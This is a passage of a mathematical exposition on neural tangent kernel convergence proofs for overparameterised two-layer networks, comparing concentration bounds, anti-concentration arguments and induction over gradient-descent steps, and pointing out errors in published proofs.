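The proof overestimates the required width when the inputs are nearly orthogonal. For 100 exactly orthogonal inputs and δ = 0.01, H∞ is half the identity matrix, λ0 = 1/2, and the formula gives a width of 4.6 million neurons. But the off-diagonal entries of H(0) are zero at any width because x_i·x_j = 0, so only the 100 diagonal entries can deviate. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over those entries shows that 317 neurons suffice.

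The bound is loose partly because it allows every entry the full range of 1 and partly because it uses the Frobenius norm, which equals ‖M‖ only when M has rank one. If the errors in an n-by-n matrix behave like independent noise of size s, the Frobenius norm is about ns, while the largest eigenvalue is about 2s√n.

### Matrix Bernstein and its variance term

Matrix Bernstein bounds the largest eigenvalue of the error directly. It needs two numbers. The range α is a bound on ‖A_r − H∞‖ that holds for every possible neuron. The variance β is ‖E[(A_r − H∞)²]‖, the norm of the average squared error of one neuron. The inequality is

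P(‖H(0) − H∞‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2n exp(−mt² / (2β + 2αt/3)).

Setting t = λ0/4 and solving for the width gives

m ≥ (32β/λ0² + 8α/(3λ0)) log(2n/δ).

The range is divided by λ0 and the variance by λ0², so for small λ0 the variance usually determines the width. For any unit-length inputs, α ≤ n and β ≤ n². These two bounds alone give the same n²/λ0² as the elementary argument, so the gain comes entirely from a better estimate of β.

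For orthogonal inputs, Song and Yang compute α = 1/2 and β = 1/4, for which the formula gives a required width of 344 neurons at n = 100. They also drew 100 random inputs in 20 dimensions and 1,000 random neurons. The deviation ‖A_r − H∞‖ never exceeded 6, compared with a worst-case bound of 100. Since β ≤ α², if 6 were a true bound, β would be at most 36, compared with 10,000 in the worst case.

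These values are so small because A_r is the matrix of inner products among the inputs that activate neuron r, so its eigenvalues cannot exceed ‖X‖², the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix of inner products x_i·x_j. Therefore β ≤ ‖X‖² ‖H∞‖. When the inputs point in many different directions, ‖X‖² is close to n/d or 1, whichever is larger. It reaches n only when all the inputs lie along one line.

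### Matrix Chernoff

The convergence proof only needs a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, and that is easier to get than closeness in every direction. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, use a matrix Chernoff bound for this purpose. No A_r has a negative eigenvalue, and none has an eigenvalue above ‖X‖². Under these conditions

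P(λ_min(H(0)) ≤ λ0/2) ≤ n exp(−0.153 mλ0/‖X‖²).

Keeping three quarters of λ0 instead of half lowers the constant to 0.034. In both cases the required width is of order (‖X‖²/λ0) log(n/δ), which scales as 1/λ0 rather than the 1/λ0² in the other bounds.

The table gives the width at which each bound guarantees λ_min(H(0)) ≥ 3λ0/4 with probability 0.99, for the two-input examples from earlier and for 100 orthogonal inputs.

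| Bound | Two inputs at 60° (λ0 = 0.333) | Two inputs at 8° (λ0 = 0.027) | 100 orthogonal inputs (λ0 = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding and Frobenius norm | 1,930 | 287,000 | 4,640,000 |
| Matrix Bernstein | 855 | 249,000 | 344 |
| Matrix Chernoff | 700 | 11,300 | 538 |

In the middle column, matrix Bernstein barely improves on the elementary proof. When two inputs are 8 degrees apart, almost every neuron is either on for both or off for both, and these neurons produce large fluctuations in the average of the two predictions. The smallest eigenvalue corresponds to the difference of the two predictions, and more than four fifths of it comes from the 4.5 per cent of neurons that are on for only one input. The large fluctuations weaken the matrix Bernstein bound even though they hardly affect the difference, whereas matrix Chernoff measures fluctuations in each direction relative to the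 mean in that direction.

However, matrix Chernoff gives no upper bound on ‖H(0) − H∞‖. Arora and colleagues' result on how fast the network fits each component of the labels requires H(0) to be close to H∞ in every direction, so the Chernoff bound cannot replace the other bounds in that proof.

### How much the variance proxy changes the numbers

The exact value of β is rarely known in a proof, so an upper bound called a variance proxy is used instead. The standard choice is the square of the largest possible size of a single neuron's matrix. Zhu noticed how loose this is while formalising the argument in Lean, because the verified version of matrix Bernstein takes the proxy as an explicit input. The row-covariance proxy ‖E[A²]‖ instead averages the squared matrix over neurons. This refinement is classical, and Zhu does not present it as new, but measures how much it improves on the standard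 choice for kernel matrices.

Zhu's network uses tanh and trains both layers, so a neuron with inner products z_i = w·x_i contributes the matrix

A_ij = tanh(z_i) tanh(z_j) + tanh′(z_i) tanh′(z_j) x_i·x_j.

The neurons come in identical pairs with output signs +1 and −1, which makes the initial output exactly zero. Both members of a pair have the same matrix, so m neurons supply only m/2 independent ones. For inputs of length 1, ‖A‖ ≤ 2n, and the standard proxy is therefore 4n². With v standing for whichever proxy is in use, matrix Bernstein guarantees a deviation below t at a width of

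m = 2 log(4n/δ) (2v + 4nt/3) / t².

(In Zhu's paper m is the sample size and p the width.)

For each of two problem sizes, Zhu drew ten sets of inputs uniformly from the sphere and estimated v for each set from 400,000 random weight vectors. The deviation t was 0.3 and δ was 0.01.

| | 16 inputs, 8 dimensions | 32 inputs, 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard proxy, 4n² | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Row-covariance proxy, median | 19.7 | 33.6 |
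| Width with the standard proxy | 400,108 | 1,724,321 |
| Width with the row-covariance proxy, median (range) | 8,903 (7,499–11,225) | 16,797 (14,244–18,263) |
| Reduction, median (range) | 45 times (36–53) | 103 times (94–121) |

Doubling n and d quadruples the standard proxy but less than doubled the other in these draws, so the reduction grows with problem size. Lean certifies the inequality, but the values of v are Monte Carlo estimates, and an underestimate would make the resulting width too small. As a check, Zhu added three standard errors to every estimate, which raised the largest width in the table only from 18,263 to 18,618.

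The proxy must also be computed for a fixed dataset. Averaging over random inputs as well makes the off-diagonal entries of E[A²] cancel, because tanh is an odd function, and the ratio between the two proxies then appears to be 268 and 652 in the two cases. For any actual dataset the entries do not cancel, and the median ratios are 52 and 122. The version of the paper Zhu submitted for review reported reductions by factors of 96 and 67, but those figures came from clipped ReLU, which the formal theorem does not cover. The tanh figures replace them.

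A deviation of 0.3 is too large for the convergence proof. Zhu estimates λ0 at between 0.048 and 0.066 for the 16-input datasets and between 0.054 and 0.086 for the 32-input ones, so a kernel matrix within 0.3 of its mean could still have an eigenvalue of zero. At the deviation the proof needs, about λ0/2, the row-covariance proxy still requires 550,000 to 1.4 million neurons for 16 inputs and 590,000 to 1.9 million for 32. The standard proxy requires 33 to 61 million and 85 to 210 million. The median reduction is 51 times for 16 inputs and 119 times for 32, slightly larger than at a deviation of 0.3. Zhu's machine-checked convergence theorem still uses the standard proxy, and its total width depends mostly on a different condition, which limits how much the kernel changes during training.

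### When λ0 is positive

These bounds are useless if λ0 = 0. Du and colleagues prove that λ0 > 0 for ReLU when no two inputs are parallel. H∞ is the matrix of inner products of the functions φ_i(w) = x_i 1{w·x_i ≥ 0}, so it is positive definite exactly when these functions are linearly independent. Suppose Σ c_i φ_i = 0. The function φ_i jumps by x_i across the hyperplane w·x_i = 0 and is constant elsewhere. If no other input is parallel to x_i, this hyperplane contains a point that lies on none of the other hyperplanes. Near that point only φ_i jumps, so the sum jumps by c_i x_i. Since the sum is zero, c_i = 0.

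Two identical inputs give H∞ two identical rows, and hence λ0 = 0. Opposite inputs count as parallel as well, although a single opposite pair does no harm: for x and −x alone, H∞ is half the identity. Several pairs together can be fatal. Place six inputs at the corners of a regular hexagon centred at the origin. The closed form for H∞ gives entries of 1/2, 1/6, −1/12 and 0 for angles of 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees. For the vector of alternating signs (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) the eigenvalue is

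1/2 − 2·(1/6) + 2·(−1/12) − 0 = 0.

More width cannot fix this, because max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z, which makes f(x) − f(−x) a linear function of x for every network of this form. Three corners of the hexagon, each 120 degrees from the next, add up to the zero vector, so the differences at those corners add up to zero. Alternating labels of +1 and −1 would make each difference 2, so no weights fit them.

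Adding a constant input coordinate, which acts as a bias, ensures that distinct inputs are never parallel. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* appends a 1 to every input and rescales the result to length 1.

Whether λ0 > 0 also depends on the activation and the distribution of the starting weights. With the linear activation σ(z) = z, H∞ is the matrix of inner products x_i·x_j, whose rank is at most d, so λ0 = 0 whenever n > d. Zhu points out that tanh behaves the same way if every neuron starts at w = 0 with zero bias, because tanh has slope 1 there. Zhu's theorem allows any distribution of starting weights, so it must assume λ0 > 0. For Gaussian weights the assumption is mild. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) cites a 2025 result by Carvalho and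 colleagues that the limiting kernel matrix is positive definite for any non-polynomial activation and training data in general position.

### How λ0 shrinks as inputs approach each other

For two inputs at a small angle θ, measured in radians, the closed form gives

λ0 = 1/2 − cos θ (π − θ)/(2π) ≈ θ/(2π) + θ²/4.

The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at most that of any 2×2 principal submatrix, so the closest pair of inputs gives an upper bound on λ0, however well separated the other inputs are. The closest pair also limits the smallest eigenvalue at finite width. According to *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021), the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is below 3θ/(4π) + 3θ²/8, which is 1.5 times the two-input approximation, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−m/24) − 2e^(−mθ/12).

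A lower bound is harder to prove, since many moderately close inputs could together produce a much smaller eigenvalue than any pair does. Let s be the smallest distance between any input and another input or its opposite. For inputs on the sphere in at least three dimensions, and a network that trains both layers, Karhadkar and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue is at least of order s²/d³, up to logarithms. Their proof expands the neurons' responses in spherical harmonics, the analogue on a sphere of sine waves. Distinguishing inputs at distance s takes harmonics of high enough frequency, but a ReLU neuron responds only weakly to high frequencies, which leads to the factor s². The upper bound is of order s when the closest inputs are near each other rather than near each other's opposites. The true rate for a general dataset therefore lies between s and s².

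Earlier lower bounds on the smallest eigenvalue required the dimension d to grow at least like log n, where n is the sample size. The bounds of Karhadkar and colleagues also hold for fixed d. For n inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, they place the smallest eigenvalue between about n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithms. Both bounds are constants when d is of order log n, but for 1,000 points in three dimensions they are about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. In that case ‖X‖² is about n/d, or 333. Ignoring constants and logarithms, matrix Chernoff then requires between 330,000 and 330 million neurons, and the elementary bound requires between 10¹² and 10¹⁸.

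## Neurons close to the switching threshold

After showing that H(0) is close to H∞, the proof must bound how far H(t) drifts from H(0) as the weights move. Each entry H_ij is x_i·x_j times the fraction of neurons that are on for both inputs. The inputs are fixed, so H changes only when an inner product w_r·x_i changes sign, however far the weights move. When neuron r switches at x_i, each entry in row i and column i changes by at most 1/m.

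A neuron can switch at x_i only if it started close to its threshold there. If w lies within distance R of w_r(0), then w·x_i differs from w_r(0)·x_i by at most R, because x_i has length 1. The two signs can therefore differ only if |w_r(0)·x_i| ≤ R, so the number of neurons that can switch is at most the number that start this close to zero.

Few neurons start within R of the switching threshold when R is small. The inner product w_r(0)·x_i is a standard Gaussian variable, whose density never exceeds 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, so it falls between −R and R with probability at most 2R/√(2π) ≈ 0.8R. Such bounds are called anti-concentration inequalities, because they limit the probability that a random quantity falls near a given value. With R = 0.01 and 10,000 neurons, on average at most 80 neurons can switch at any one input.

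### From the count to the kernel matrix

Lemma 3.2 of Du and colleagues uses this count to bound the kernel. Let A_ir be the event that some vector w within distance R of w_r(0) gives the neuron a different on-off state at x_i than w_r(0) does. Apart from a boundary case of probability zero, this is the event |w_r(0)·x_i| < R.

1. By anti-concentration, P(A_ir) ≤ 2R/√(2π).
2. Take any weights w_1, …, w_m with each w_r within R of its start, and let H be their kernel matrix. Neuron r can contribute differently to H_ij and H_ij(0) only if A_ir or A_jr occurs. So |H_ij − H_ij(0)| is at most the fraction of neurons for which one of these events occurs, and the average of that fraction is at most 4R/√(2π).
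3. Summed over all n² entries, the average total change is at most 4n²R/√(2π). By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the total is at most 4n²R/(√(2π)δ).
4. The norm ‖H − H(0)‖ is no larger than the sum of the absolute entries, so it is at most λ0/4 whenever R ≤ √(2π)δλ0/(16n²) ≈ 0.157 δλ0/n².

This is the margin left over from initialisation, so λ_min(H) stays at or above λ0/2.

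### Why the event says "there exists"

The trained weight w_r(t) depends on all the starting weights, because every neuron affects the prediction errors used to update the others. It is no longer Gaussian, and the events "neuron r has switched by time t" are not independent across neurons. Calculating their probabilities directly would be very difficult.

The event A_ir avoids this difficulty because it covers every position that the weight vector could take in the ball of radius R, and its only source of randomness is w_r(0). On the good event, the bound holds simultaneously for all weights in these balls, including any that gradient descent produces. R must be fixed before the random draw, since otherwise A_ir would depend on the other neurons through R. The induction over training steps has to show that the weights stay within distance R of their initial values.

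Two published proofs contain a mistake at this point. In one of them, Arora and colleagues bound the indicator that neuron r has switched by the sum of two others, one for |w_r(0)·x_i| ≤ R and one for the neuron having moved farther than R. Some neuron moves farther than R with probability at most δ, so the second indicator contributes at most 2δ to the expected change of an entry, but the paper has 2δ/m. Summing over n² entries and dividing by δ in Markov's inequality turns 2δ into 2n², while the proof allows a change of only λ0/4, which is at most 1/8.

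*Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cocola and Hand, 2020) studies networks trained to match a function's derivatives as well as its values. The paper has the correct 2δ in the average, but after applying Markov's inequality it gives 2n²/m instead of 2n².

Both proofs are easy to repair. On the event that no neuron moves farther than R, the movement term is zero, so Markov's inequality is needed only for the term that depends on the starting weights. The conclusions still hold, with a slightly larger failure probability. In *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, Razborov (2022) keeps the random and deterministic parts of his proof strictly separate to avoid such mistakes, noting that "quantifiers and randomization do not get along well in one argument".

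### What a sharper tail bound saves

Markov's inequality does not use the independence of the neurons. For a fixed pair (i, j), the m events "A_ir or A_jr" are independent, and each has probability at most 1.6R. Song and Yang therefore use Bernstein's inequality to show that the fraction of neurons for which the event occurs exceeds 3R with probability at most exp(−mR/10). By a union bound over the n² pairs, every entry changes by at most 3R with probability at least 1 − n² exp(−mR/10). The Frobenius norm of the change is then at most 3nR, so the proof can allow a movement of R = λ0/(12n).

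The allowed movement thus grows by a factor of order n/δ. The 1/δ comes from the exponential tail, and the n comes from using Bernstein's inequality to bound every entry at once, whereas Markov's inequality bounds only their sum. The table gives the allowed movement at δ = 0.01 for the earlier examples.

| | Two inputs at 60° | Two inputs at 8° | 100 orthogonal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed R, Markov | 0.00013 | 0.000011 | 0.000000078 |
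| Allowed R, Bernstein | 0.014 | 0.0011 | 0.00042 |
| Width at which the Bernstein step holds | 4,300 | 53,000 | 330,000 |

The gain greatly affects the final width, because the distance a neuron moves shrinks like 1/√m and the required width therefore grows like 1/R². Two of the three factors of 1/δ in the 2018 width condition come from Lemma 3.2, and the third comes from Markov's inequality for the initial error.

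Hoeffding's inequality would also remove the 1/δ, but it doesn't account for the small variance of a rare event. It requires about 40 million neurons to keep the fraction within R of its mean for the 100 inputs in the table. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) uses Bernstein's inequality for the same reason, to bound the number of neurons that could switch at each training input.

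Song and Yang's proof has two small flaws, neither of which affects their theorem. Their lemma states a bound of 2nR where the proof gives 3nR, but they later choose R = λ0/(64n), which is small enough for the 3nR bound to suffice. They also describe the change in neuron r's contribution as a function of its starting weight alone, which is false for trained weights. Replacing that change with the indicator of "A_ir or A_jr" fixes the argument without altering the rest of the calculation.

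The bound is still loose for nearly orthogonal inputs, because it replaces every factor |x_i·x_j| with 1. For exactly orthogonal inputs, only the diagonal entries can change, and each changes by at most about 0.8R in a wide network. With λ0 = 1/2, a movement of about 0.15 would then be acceptable, instead of 0.00042.

### Smooth activations

With a smooth activation, the kernel changes slightly whenever any weight moves, but bounding the change does not require counting neurons. If training changes only the first layer, H_ij is x_i·x_j times the average over neurons of σ′(w_r·x_i)σ′(w_r·x_j). For tanh, σ′ lies between 0 and 1, and the slope of σ′ never exceeds 1 in absolute value. If a neuron's weight vector moves by at most R, each factor changes by at most R and the product by at most 2R. This bound holds with certainty for every neuron and every starting point.

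The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so an arbitrarily small movement of a single neuron can change the product by 1. Such jumps are rare, and the expected change over random neurons is only 1.6R, about the same as for tanh. A smooth activation therefore removes the need for a probability bound but hardly improves the dependence on n.

For tanh and inputs of length at most 1, the conditions of Zhu's machine-checked theorem reduce to 14nR < λ0/4, or R < λ0/(56n). Neither δ nor the distribution of the starting weights appears in this inequality. Zhu leaves ReLU to future work and suggests smoothing the activation or using a similar device.

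### Where the count fails

The number of neurons near the threshold depends on how spread out the initial inner products are. Arora and colleagues draw the weights with standard deviation κ ≤ 1, which raises the bound on P(A_ir) to 2R/(√(2π)κ). At κ = 0.01, the value in their experiments, a hundred times as many neurons may lie within R of the threshold as at κ = 1, and the required width grows by a factor of 1/κ² = 10,000. If every neuron starts at w = 0, all of them are exactly on the threshold and the bound is uninformative.

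Discrete weights can put many neurons exactly at the switching threshold, even at ordinary scale. Suppose each weight coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input has two equal non-zero coordinates and is zero elsewhere. The inner product is then exactly zero for on average half of the neurons, and an arbitrarily small movement can switch them off, so P(A_ir) is at least 1/2 for every positive R.

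Moving the threshold away from the bulk of the distribution reduces the number of neurons that can switch. *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias* (2023) studies networks whose neurons switch on only when the inner product exceeds a bias B. The bound on the probability of switching then contains a factor of about exp(−B²/2), which is 0.011 at B = 3. However, λ0 also falls, so the proof can tolerate much less change. λ0 cannot exceed the smallest diagonal entry of H∞, and these entries are proportional to the probability that a neuron is on, which is 0.13 per cent at B = 3, compared with 50 per cent at B = 0.

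The probability bound 2R/√(2π) holds for an input x_i of any length ℓ > 0, because both the starting inner product and its largest possible change scale with ℓ. A zero input has inner product zero with every weight vector, so anti-concentration fails completely. The neuron's state at that input never changes, but the corresponding row of the kernel matrix is zero, so λ0 = 0. The network's output there is always 0 and cannot fit any other label. *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling* (2023) accordingly assumes 0 < ‖x_i‖ ≤ 1 in its version of the lemma. Du and colleagues note that their theorem extends to inputs whose lengths lie between two positive constants, with a width that depends on the ratio of the constants.

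The argument also fails when the weights move far. The bound 2R/√(2π) exceeds 1 once R is above 1.25, and the bound on the kernel stops being useful at a much smaller R, of order λ0/n.

### How many neurons switch in practice

Du and colleagues tested the mechanism on synthetic data. They drew n = 1000 inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in d = 1000 dimensions, gave them standard Gaussian labels, and ran 100 epochs of gradient descent with a fixed step size at several widths. They recorded the fraction of the mn neuron-input pairs whose sign differed from its initial value, and the largest distance any weight vector had moved. As the width grew, both fell and the loss decreased faster. These trends agree with the theory, but the experiment cannot test the theorem itself, which requires at least 10¹⁸ neurons for n = 1000 if its unstated constant is 1.

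Razborov trained only the first layer, on inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere in 100 dimensions, and counted every pair that switched at least once. The table gives averages over ten runs with 1000 inputs. The typical movement is the root mean square over neurons.

| Width | Pairs that switched | Typical movement of a neuron | Smallest kernel eigenvalue, end relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
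| 100 | 23% | 7.9 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 17% | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 11% | 3.2 | 0.84 |
| 1000 | 7.6% | 2.2 | 0.91 |

The neurons move much farther than Lemma 3.2 permits. At width 1000, about 97 per cent of neurons start within 2.2 of the threshold for any given input, so nearly all could have switched, but only 7.6 per cent did. The lemma allows for the worst case, in which every neuron moves straight towards the threshold for that input. A movement of length 2.2 in a random direction in 100 dimensions has a component of only about 0.22 along x_i, and a shift of that size would switch about 7 per cent of the neurons.

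Razborov's own analysis uses the total movement of all neurons instead of the largest movement of any one neuron. It requires a stronger property of the starting weights, that for every input and every R at once, the number of neurons within R of the threshold is at most of order mR + 1, up to logarithms. So at most about nmR neuron-input pairs start within R of the threshold. Any other pair can switch only if its inner product changes by more than R. When n ≥ d, the squared changes over all pairs add up to at most about n²/d, so at most n²/(dR²) of these other pairs switch. The two counts are equal at R = (n/(dm))^(1/3), and this value also bounds the fraction of pairs that switch. At width 1000 with 1000 inputs, the bound is 22 per cent, about three times the observed value.

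Training can succeed even when much of the activation pattern changes. In a single run with 5000 inputs and only 100 neurons, 42 per cent of the neuron-input pairs switched and the smallest eigenvalue fell to 36 per cent of its initial value, but gradient descent still converged. However, success in this range can depend on the labels. When Razborov chose labels that put the entire initial error on one input, with 2000 inputs and 100 neurons, the error increased at some step in all ten runs, and he stopped them.

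## Induction over gradient-descent steps

On the good event, the smallest eigenvalue of H stays at or above λ0/2 as long as no weight vector moves farther than R ≈ 0.157 δλ0/n² from its starting point. The proof must also show that the weights stay within this distance during training. Small movement, a stable kernel matrix and a fast-falling loss all depend on one another, so Du and colleagues avoid circular reasoning by using a first-exit argument for gradient flow and induction for gradient descent.

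If training stops at a fixed time, bounding how far the weights move involves no circular argument. H(t) is a matrix of inner products, so it has no negative eigenvalues, and the error ‖y − u(t)‖ cannot grow under gradient flow. Each weight vector therefore moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) ‖y − u(0)‖, and by time t it has moved at most t times that amount. The lecture notes of Du and Rangarajan use a bound of this form, Ct/√m, which they get by treating the predictions as constant. The width needed to keep the bound below a fixed value grows like t², so no finite width is enough for all times. A theorem about unlimited training has to use the decay of the error.

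### The proof in continuous time

Fix one draw from the good event. Assuming the eigenvalue bound up to time t gives a limit on movement, in three steps.

1. Suppose λ_min(H(s)) ≥ λ0/2 for every s from 0 to t. Then ‖y − u(s)‖² ≤ e^(−λ0 s) ‖y − u(0)‖² for all these s.
2. The velocity of w_r is (a_r/√m) Σ_i (y_i − u_i(s)) 1{w_r(s)·x_i ≥ 0} x_i. The inputs have length 1, so the speed is at most (1/√m) Σ_i |y_i − u_i(s)|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most √(n/m) ‖y − u(s)‖, and hence at most √(n/m) e^(−λ0 s/2) ‖y − u(0)‖.
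3. The integral of e^(−λ0 s/2) over all s ≥ 0 is 2/λ0. Therefore

‖w_r(t) − w_r(0)‖ ≤ R′ = 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m λ0).

The published lemma of Du and colleagues gives R′ = √n ‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ0), which is half the correct value. Its proof integrates e^(−λ0 s), the decay of the squared error, but the speed of the weights depends on the error itself, which decays as e^(−λ0 s/2). An appendix lemma in the same paper uses the right exponent, as do Cocola and Hand. Because the required width grows with the square of R′, the correction multiplies the width by four and changes no exponent in the theorem.

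Suppose R′ < R, and suppose for contradiction that some weight vector reaches distance R from its initial value. Let t0 be the first time this happens. No weight vector is farther than R from its initial value between times 0 and t0, so the eigenvalue bound holds on that interval. By the three steps, every weight vector is then within R′ of its initial value at t0, which contradicts one of them being at distance R > R′. So for all t, the weight vectors stay within R of their initial values, the eigenvalue bound holds, and ‖y − u(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ0 t) ‖y − u(0)‖².

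The appendix of Du and colleagues defines t0 by the squared distance reaching R, which must be a misprint. For R = 7.8×10⁻⁸, a value that appears below, a squared distance of R is a distance of 2.8×10⁻⁴, about 3,600 times what the eigenvalue bound allows.

### Why the inequality is strict, and where continuity enters

The argument assumes that the movement is at most R and derives that it is at most R′, which must be smaller than R for the argument to prove anything. For example, the function q(t) = t starts at 0 and satisfies the implication "if q has stayed at or below 1 up to time t, then q(t) ≤ 1" at every t, yet it exceeds 1 once t > 1. If the conclusion is strengthened to q(t) ≤ 1/2, the implication is false for this q, for instance at t = 0.7.

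For gradient flow, the argument still works when R′ = R, because the integral in step 3 is strictly smaller than 2/λ0 over any finite time. The condition R′ < R makes this observation unnecessary.

Terence Tao's textbook *Nonlinear dispersive equations* gives the general form of the argument, which analysts call a bootstrap or continuity argument. It involves a hypothesis H(t) and a conclusion C(t) for each time t, and four conditions guarantee that C(t) holds throughout:

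- H(t) implies C(t);
- if C(t) holds, then H holds at all times close enough to t;
- if C holds along a sequence of times, it also holds at their limit;
- H holds at some time.

H(t) is the statement that every weight vector has stayed within distance R of its initial value up to time t, and C(t) is the same statement with R′ in place of R. The three steps above prove that H(t) implies C(t). The next condition follows from R′ < R and the continuity of the weights, and the one after that follows from continuity alone. H(0) holds because no weight has moved at t = 0.

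Suppose a quantity q satisfies q ≤ 0.1 + q² at all times. Solving the quadratic shows that q is either at most 0.113 or at least 0.887. Tao describes the gap between these two bounds as an impenetrable barrier. If q is continuous and starts at 0, it cannot cross the gap, so it stays at or below 0.113. If q can jump, it may go straight from 0 to 5, and the inequality still holds because 5 ≤ 25.1.

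The weights are continuous in time because their speed is bounded, but an entry of the kernel matrix H(t) can jump by as much as 1/m when a ReLU neuron switches, so the choice of exit time matters. Cocola and Hand define the exit time as the first moment at which H(t) leaves a ball around H(0), show that H is strictly inside the ball at that moment, and claim a contradiction. This does not yet follow, because a matrix that jumps can be inside the ball at that moment and outside immediately afterwards. Since the weights are continuous, no neuron is farther than 2R from its start for a short time after the exit time. Using 2R instead of R to count the neurons that can switch then shows that H stays inside the ball during that time, which completes the contradiction. This increases the required width by a constant factor.

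The movement bound can also show that the flow exists. In his machine-checked proof for tanh, Zhu changes the differential equation outside a ball around the starting weights so that a standard existence theorem applies. The movement bound then shows that the solution never leaves the ball, so it also solves the original equation. For ReLU, Du and colleagues note in passing that the flow is, strictly speaking, a differential inclusion, which allows a range of velocities when a neuron's inner product is zero.

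### The proof for finite steps

For gradient descent with step size η, Du and colleagues use the convergence rate itself as the induction hypothesis:

‖y − u(k)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2)^k ‖y − u(0)‖².

At k = 0 this is an identity. We assume that it holds at steps 0, 1, …, k and must derive it at step k + 1.

*Movement.* The update at step k′ moves w_r by at most η√(n/m) ‖y − u(k′)‖. Under the hypothesis, the error at step k′ is at most (1 − ηλ0/2)^(k′/2) times the initial error. Since √(1 − x) ≤ 1 − x/2, these factors form a geometric series with sum at most 4/(ηλ0), and so

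‖w_r(k+1) − w_r(0)‖ ≤ R′ = 4√n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m λ0).

This is twice the gradient-flow value, because the induction hypothesis uses only half the decay rate. The bound does not depend on η or k. It covers the weights at step k + 1 but uses errors only up to step k, so it replaces the continuity argument. The sum already includes the length of the update to step k + 1, so a bound below R rules out that update moving a weight vector past R.

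In gradient flow, the chain rule gives the change in the predictions. With finite steps, a neuron may switch on or off partway through an update, in which case its output does not change in proportion to the step. Neuron r is switchable at input x_i if |w_r(0)·x_i| < R. When R′ < R, all other neurons keep their initial on-off state at x_i. By anti-concentration and Markov's inequality, there are at most 0.8 mnR/δ switchable neuron-input pairs with probability at least 1 − δ.

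Between w_r(k) and w_r(k+1), a neuron that cannot switch at x_i is a linear function of its weights. Together these neurons change the prediction u_i by exactly

η Σ_j (H_ij(k) − H⊥_ij(k)) (y_j − u_j(k)),

where H⊥_ij(k) is the part of H_ij(k) that comes from neurons switchable at x_i. For the switchable neurons there is no exact formula, but ReLU never changes by more than its input does. If there are s_i of them, they change u_i by at most η s_i √n ‖y − u(k)‖/m.

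*Adding up.* Write e for the current error vector y − u(k) and Δ for the change u(k+1) − u(k). Then

‖y − u(k+1)‖² = ‖e‖² − 2e·Δ + ‖Δ‖².

Each term is at most a multiple of ‖e‖², and the table gives the multiples.

| Source | Multiple of ‖e‖² | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The full kernel matrix H(k) | −ηλ0 | λ_min(H(k)) ≥ λ0/2 |
| Removing H⊥ from H | +1.6 ηn²R/δ | R small |
| Output changes of switchable neurons | +1.6 ηn^(3/2)R/δ | R small |
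| Second-order term ‖Δ‖² | +η²n² | η small |

The second-order term appears because a finite step can overshoot. Each prediction changes by at most η√n ‖e‖ in one update, and squaring and adding over n predictions gives η²n²‖e‖². If η ≤ λ0/(4n²), this term uses up at most ηλ0/4. The two terms from switchable neurons together use up at most another ηλ0/4 if

R ≤ 0.157 δλ0 / (n²(1 + 1/√n)).

That leaves 1 − ηλ0 + ηλ0/4 + ηλ0/4 = 1 − ηλ0/2, which is the factor in the induction hypothesis, so the induction is complete. The limit on R is the same as in the gradient-flow proof, apart from the factor 1 + 1/√n, because one count of switchable pairs controls both the drift of the kernel matrix and the errors in this table. The proof therefore uses the probability bound on that count only once.

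In this part of the paper, Du and colleagues write R = cλ0/n² "for some small positive constant c", with no δ. But no absolute constant c works, because substituting this R makes the first switching term 1.6c ηλ0/δ, which exceeds the available ηλ0/4 when c > 0.157δ. The eigenvalue bound used in this step also needs the factor of δ in R. The width in their theorem is still correct, because its factor 1/δ³ already accounts for that δ.

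The step-size condition is strict because the bound on ‖Δ‖² covers the worst possible inputs. Song and Yang replace the step-size limit λ0/n² with λ0/(αn), where α is the range in the matrix Bernstein inequality. For orthogonal inputs, this allows steps larger by a factor of order n.

### The condition in numbers

The remaining requirement is R′ < R. Solved for the width, it says

m > 4n ‖y − u(0)‖² / (λ0² R²)

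for gradient flow, and the 4 becomes 16 for gradient descent. Take n = 100, λ0 = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and ‖y − u(0)‖² = 200. For gradient flow, R is 7.8×10⁻⁸ and the width must exceed 5.2×10²¹. The published R′, without its missing factor 2, gives 1.3×10²¹. For gradient descent, R is slightly smaller, at 7.1×10⁻⁸, and the width must exceed 2.5×10²².

An initial squared error of 200 is plausible but not guaranteed. With labels of ±1, the expected error is 150, because each starting prediction has mean 0 and variance 1/2. Markov's inequality at δ = 0.1 guarantees only that the error is at most 1,500, and using that bound would multiply all these widths by 7.5.

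The formula shows where the factors in n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) come from:

- The explicit n comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step in the movement bound.
- The initial squared error contributes n/δ.
- Summing the movement over all of training contributes 1/λ0².
- The factor 1/R² contributes n⁴/(λ0²δ²).

R contributes by far the most to the required width. With the larger R = λ0/(12n) from Bernstein's inequality, the width required by the gradient-flow condition in the example drops to about 1.8×10¹⁶, still far larger than in any real network.

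The same example shows how much the circular argument improves on the fixed-time bound. At time t, the fixed-time bound on movement is λ0t/2 times R′, so the ratio grows with training time. Gradient flow must run until t = 276 to guarantee that the squared error falls by a factor of a million. By then the fixed-time bound is 6.9 times R′ and requires 48 times the width that the circular argument does.

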